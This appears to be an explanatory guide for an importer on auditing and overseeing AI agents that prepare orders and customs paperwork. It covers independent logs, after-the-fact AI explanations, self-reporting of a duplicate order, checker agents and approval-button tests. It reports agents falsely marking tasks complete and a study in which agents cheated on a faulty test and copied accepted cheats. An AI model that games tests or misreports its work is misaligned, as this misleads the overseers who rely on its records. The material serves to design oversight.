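The mandate matters because a login record shows only that the agent had access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that technical protocols can't establish what legal authority an agent acted under or whether anyone validly granted it. If several agents work on one document, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping their records consistent, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

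The gateway should write the record, and the agent should have no right to change it. Vendors often offer a "tamper-evident" log, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so that a later edit breaks the chain. The chain doesn't help if an event never entered the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A chained log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, and a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

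### The agent's own explanation

If someone asks the agent in 2029 why it put $25,500 on the entry, it will probably give a fluent answer. But it will compose that answer from whatever information is available to it then, and the answer may have little to do with what happened. Even reports written straight after the event can be wrong. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

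The importer should store the model's after-the-fact explanations separately from the record of events, with the date, the model version and the question that prompted them. Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence because it existed at the time, but it can still omit the real cause of the action.

It is also unclear how a US court would treat such an explanation. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a gap in the evidence rules when non-expert witnesses testify about what an AI told them. A manager's testimony that "the agent said it followed the invoice" would fall into that gap. A proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence went back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707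 Stalls* (2026) puts any such rule more than three years away.

### When the agent finds its own mistake

If the agent discovers that it has ordered the 1,500 lamps twice, it should stop everything related, including queued orders, automatic retries and drafts that rely on the same data. Then it should tell the purchasing manager plainly:

> I sent order 118 to the lamp supplier twice today, at 1:02 and 1:05 p.m. The supplier lists both as accepted, for a total of 3,000 lamps and $36,000. You wanted 1,500. I have stopped all orders to this supplier but have not contacted it about the duplicate. Production starts tomorrow at 8 a.m., so someone needs to call the supplier today. Both orders and the supplier's replies are in the record under 118.

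A message about "a possible sync issue" would be easier to ignore. The agent should also add new entries to the record without changing the old ones, because changing them can look like concealment.

The agent shouldn't cancel the extra order by itself. The supplier might cancel both orders, and an apology that promises to "cover any costs" could commit the importer to paying them. An authorized person decides what to admit, to whom and when, and the same applies to telling customs about a false entry. Until then, the agent can't lie. If the supplier asks about the second order, the agent can say that the purchasing manager will call. The manager should call soon, because the importer's rights may depend on prompt notice.

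### Using a second agent as a checker

A second agent can catch errors that the first one missed, but the benefit depends on how independent it is of the first. If the first agent gets 2% of fields wrong and the checker catches 90% of those errors, the error rate falls to 0.2%. If half the errors come from unclear documents that both agents misread, and the checker catches 90% of the rest, the rate falls only to 1.1%. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that nobody label work "verified" without naming the checker, its evidence and how independent it was of the agent that did the work.

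Agents can also copy bad behavior from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code that had to pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that they could pass only by cheating, which was forbidden. In the main model tested, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted".

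An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the shared record went on to cheat. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings that named the faulty test and the rule worked better when nobody had accepted the cheat. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

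Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the brand is not a reliable guide for importers. All the tasks were programming problems, and nobody has shown the same effect with invoices. But trade paperwork is labelled in a very similar way. If an agent tries tax codes until one passes, the shared folder will contain a wrong invoice marked "accepted", and the next agent may use it as an example.

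The checker should therefore work from the source documents and fill in the important fields before it sees the other agent's answers. Known bad drafts belong in the evidence record but not in the folder that agents use for examples. It also helps to start each document in a new conversation. In Vaid's tests, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. (The rate was 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.)

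### Testing before use and sampling afterwards

An approval button may not control whether an action happens. Deng and colleagues tested 59 publicly available workflows by pressing "approve" in one run and "reject" in another. Four of them carried out the action after a rejection, and three of those four didn't check the answer at all. Approved actions can also fail to happen. One popular framework recorded approvals correctly but, after certain kinds of pause, never resumed the approved work, so half of the approved actions in that test didn't happen. A customs entry left unsubmitted this way would miss its deadline.

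The importer can run these tests on a copy of its system that isn't connected to anyone outside:

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Approve a draft in one run and reject the same draft in another | One submission, then none |
| Withdraw the approval just before sending | No submission, and the approver hears why |
| Change one digit after approval | The gateway refuses the file |
| Lose the supplier's reply, delay the order, or deliver it twice | One order |
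| Restart the software while an approved document is waiting | One submission, before the deadline |

As with tariff codes, a short run of tests without a failure proves little. Deng and colleagues saw no rejected action go through in 100 tests of each model, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The importer should repeat the tests whenever the model, the connecting software or a supplier's system changes.

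After launch, someone should check every large or unusual document and compare a random sample of all documents with their sources. Suppose the agent sends 300 invoices a quarter and six are wrong. A random sample of 50 has about a one in three chance of missing all six, and a sample of 120 has about a 5% chance. The sample should come from the customers' accounts, the bank statement and customs' own list of entries rather than the importer's log, because documents may be missing from that log.
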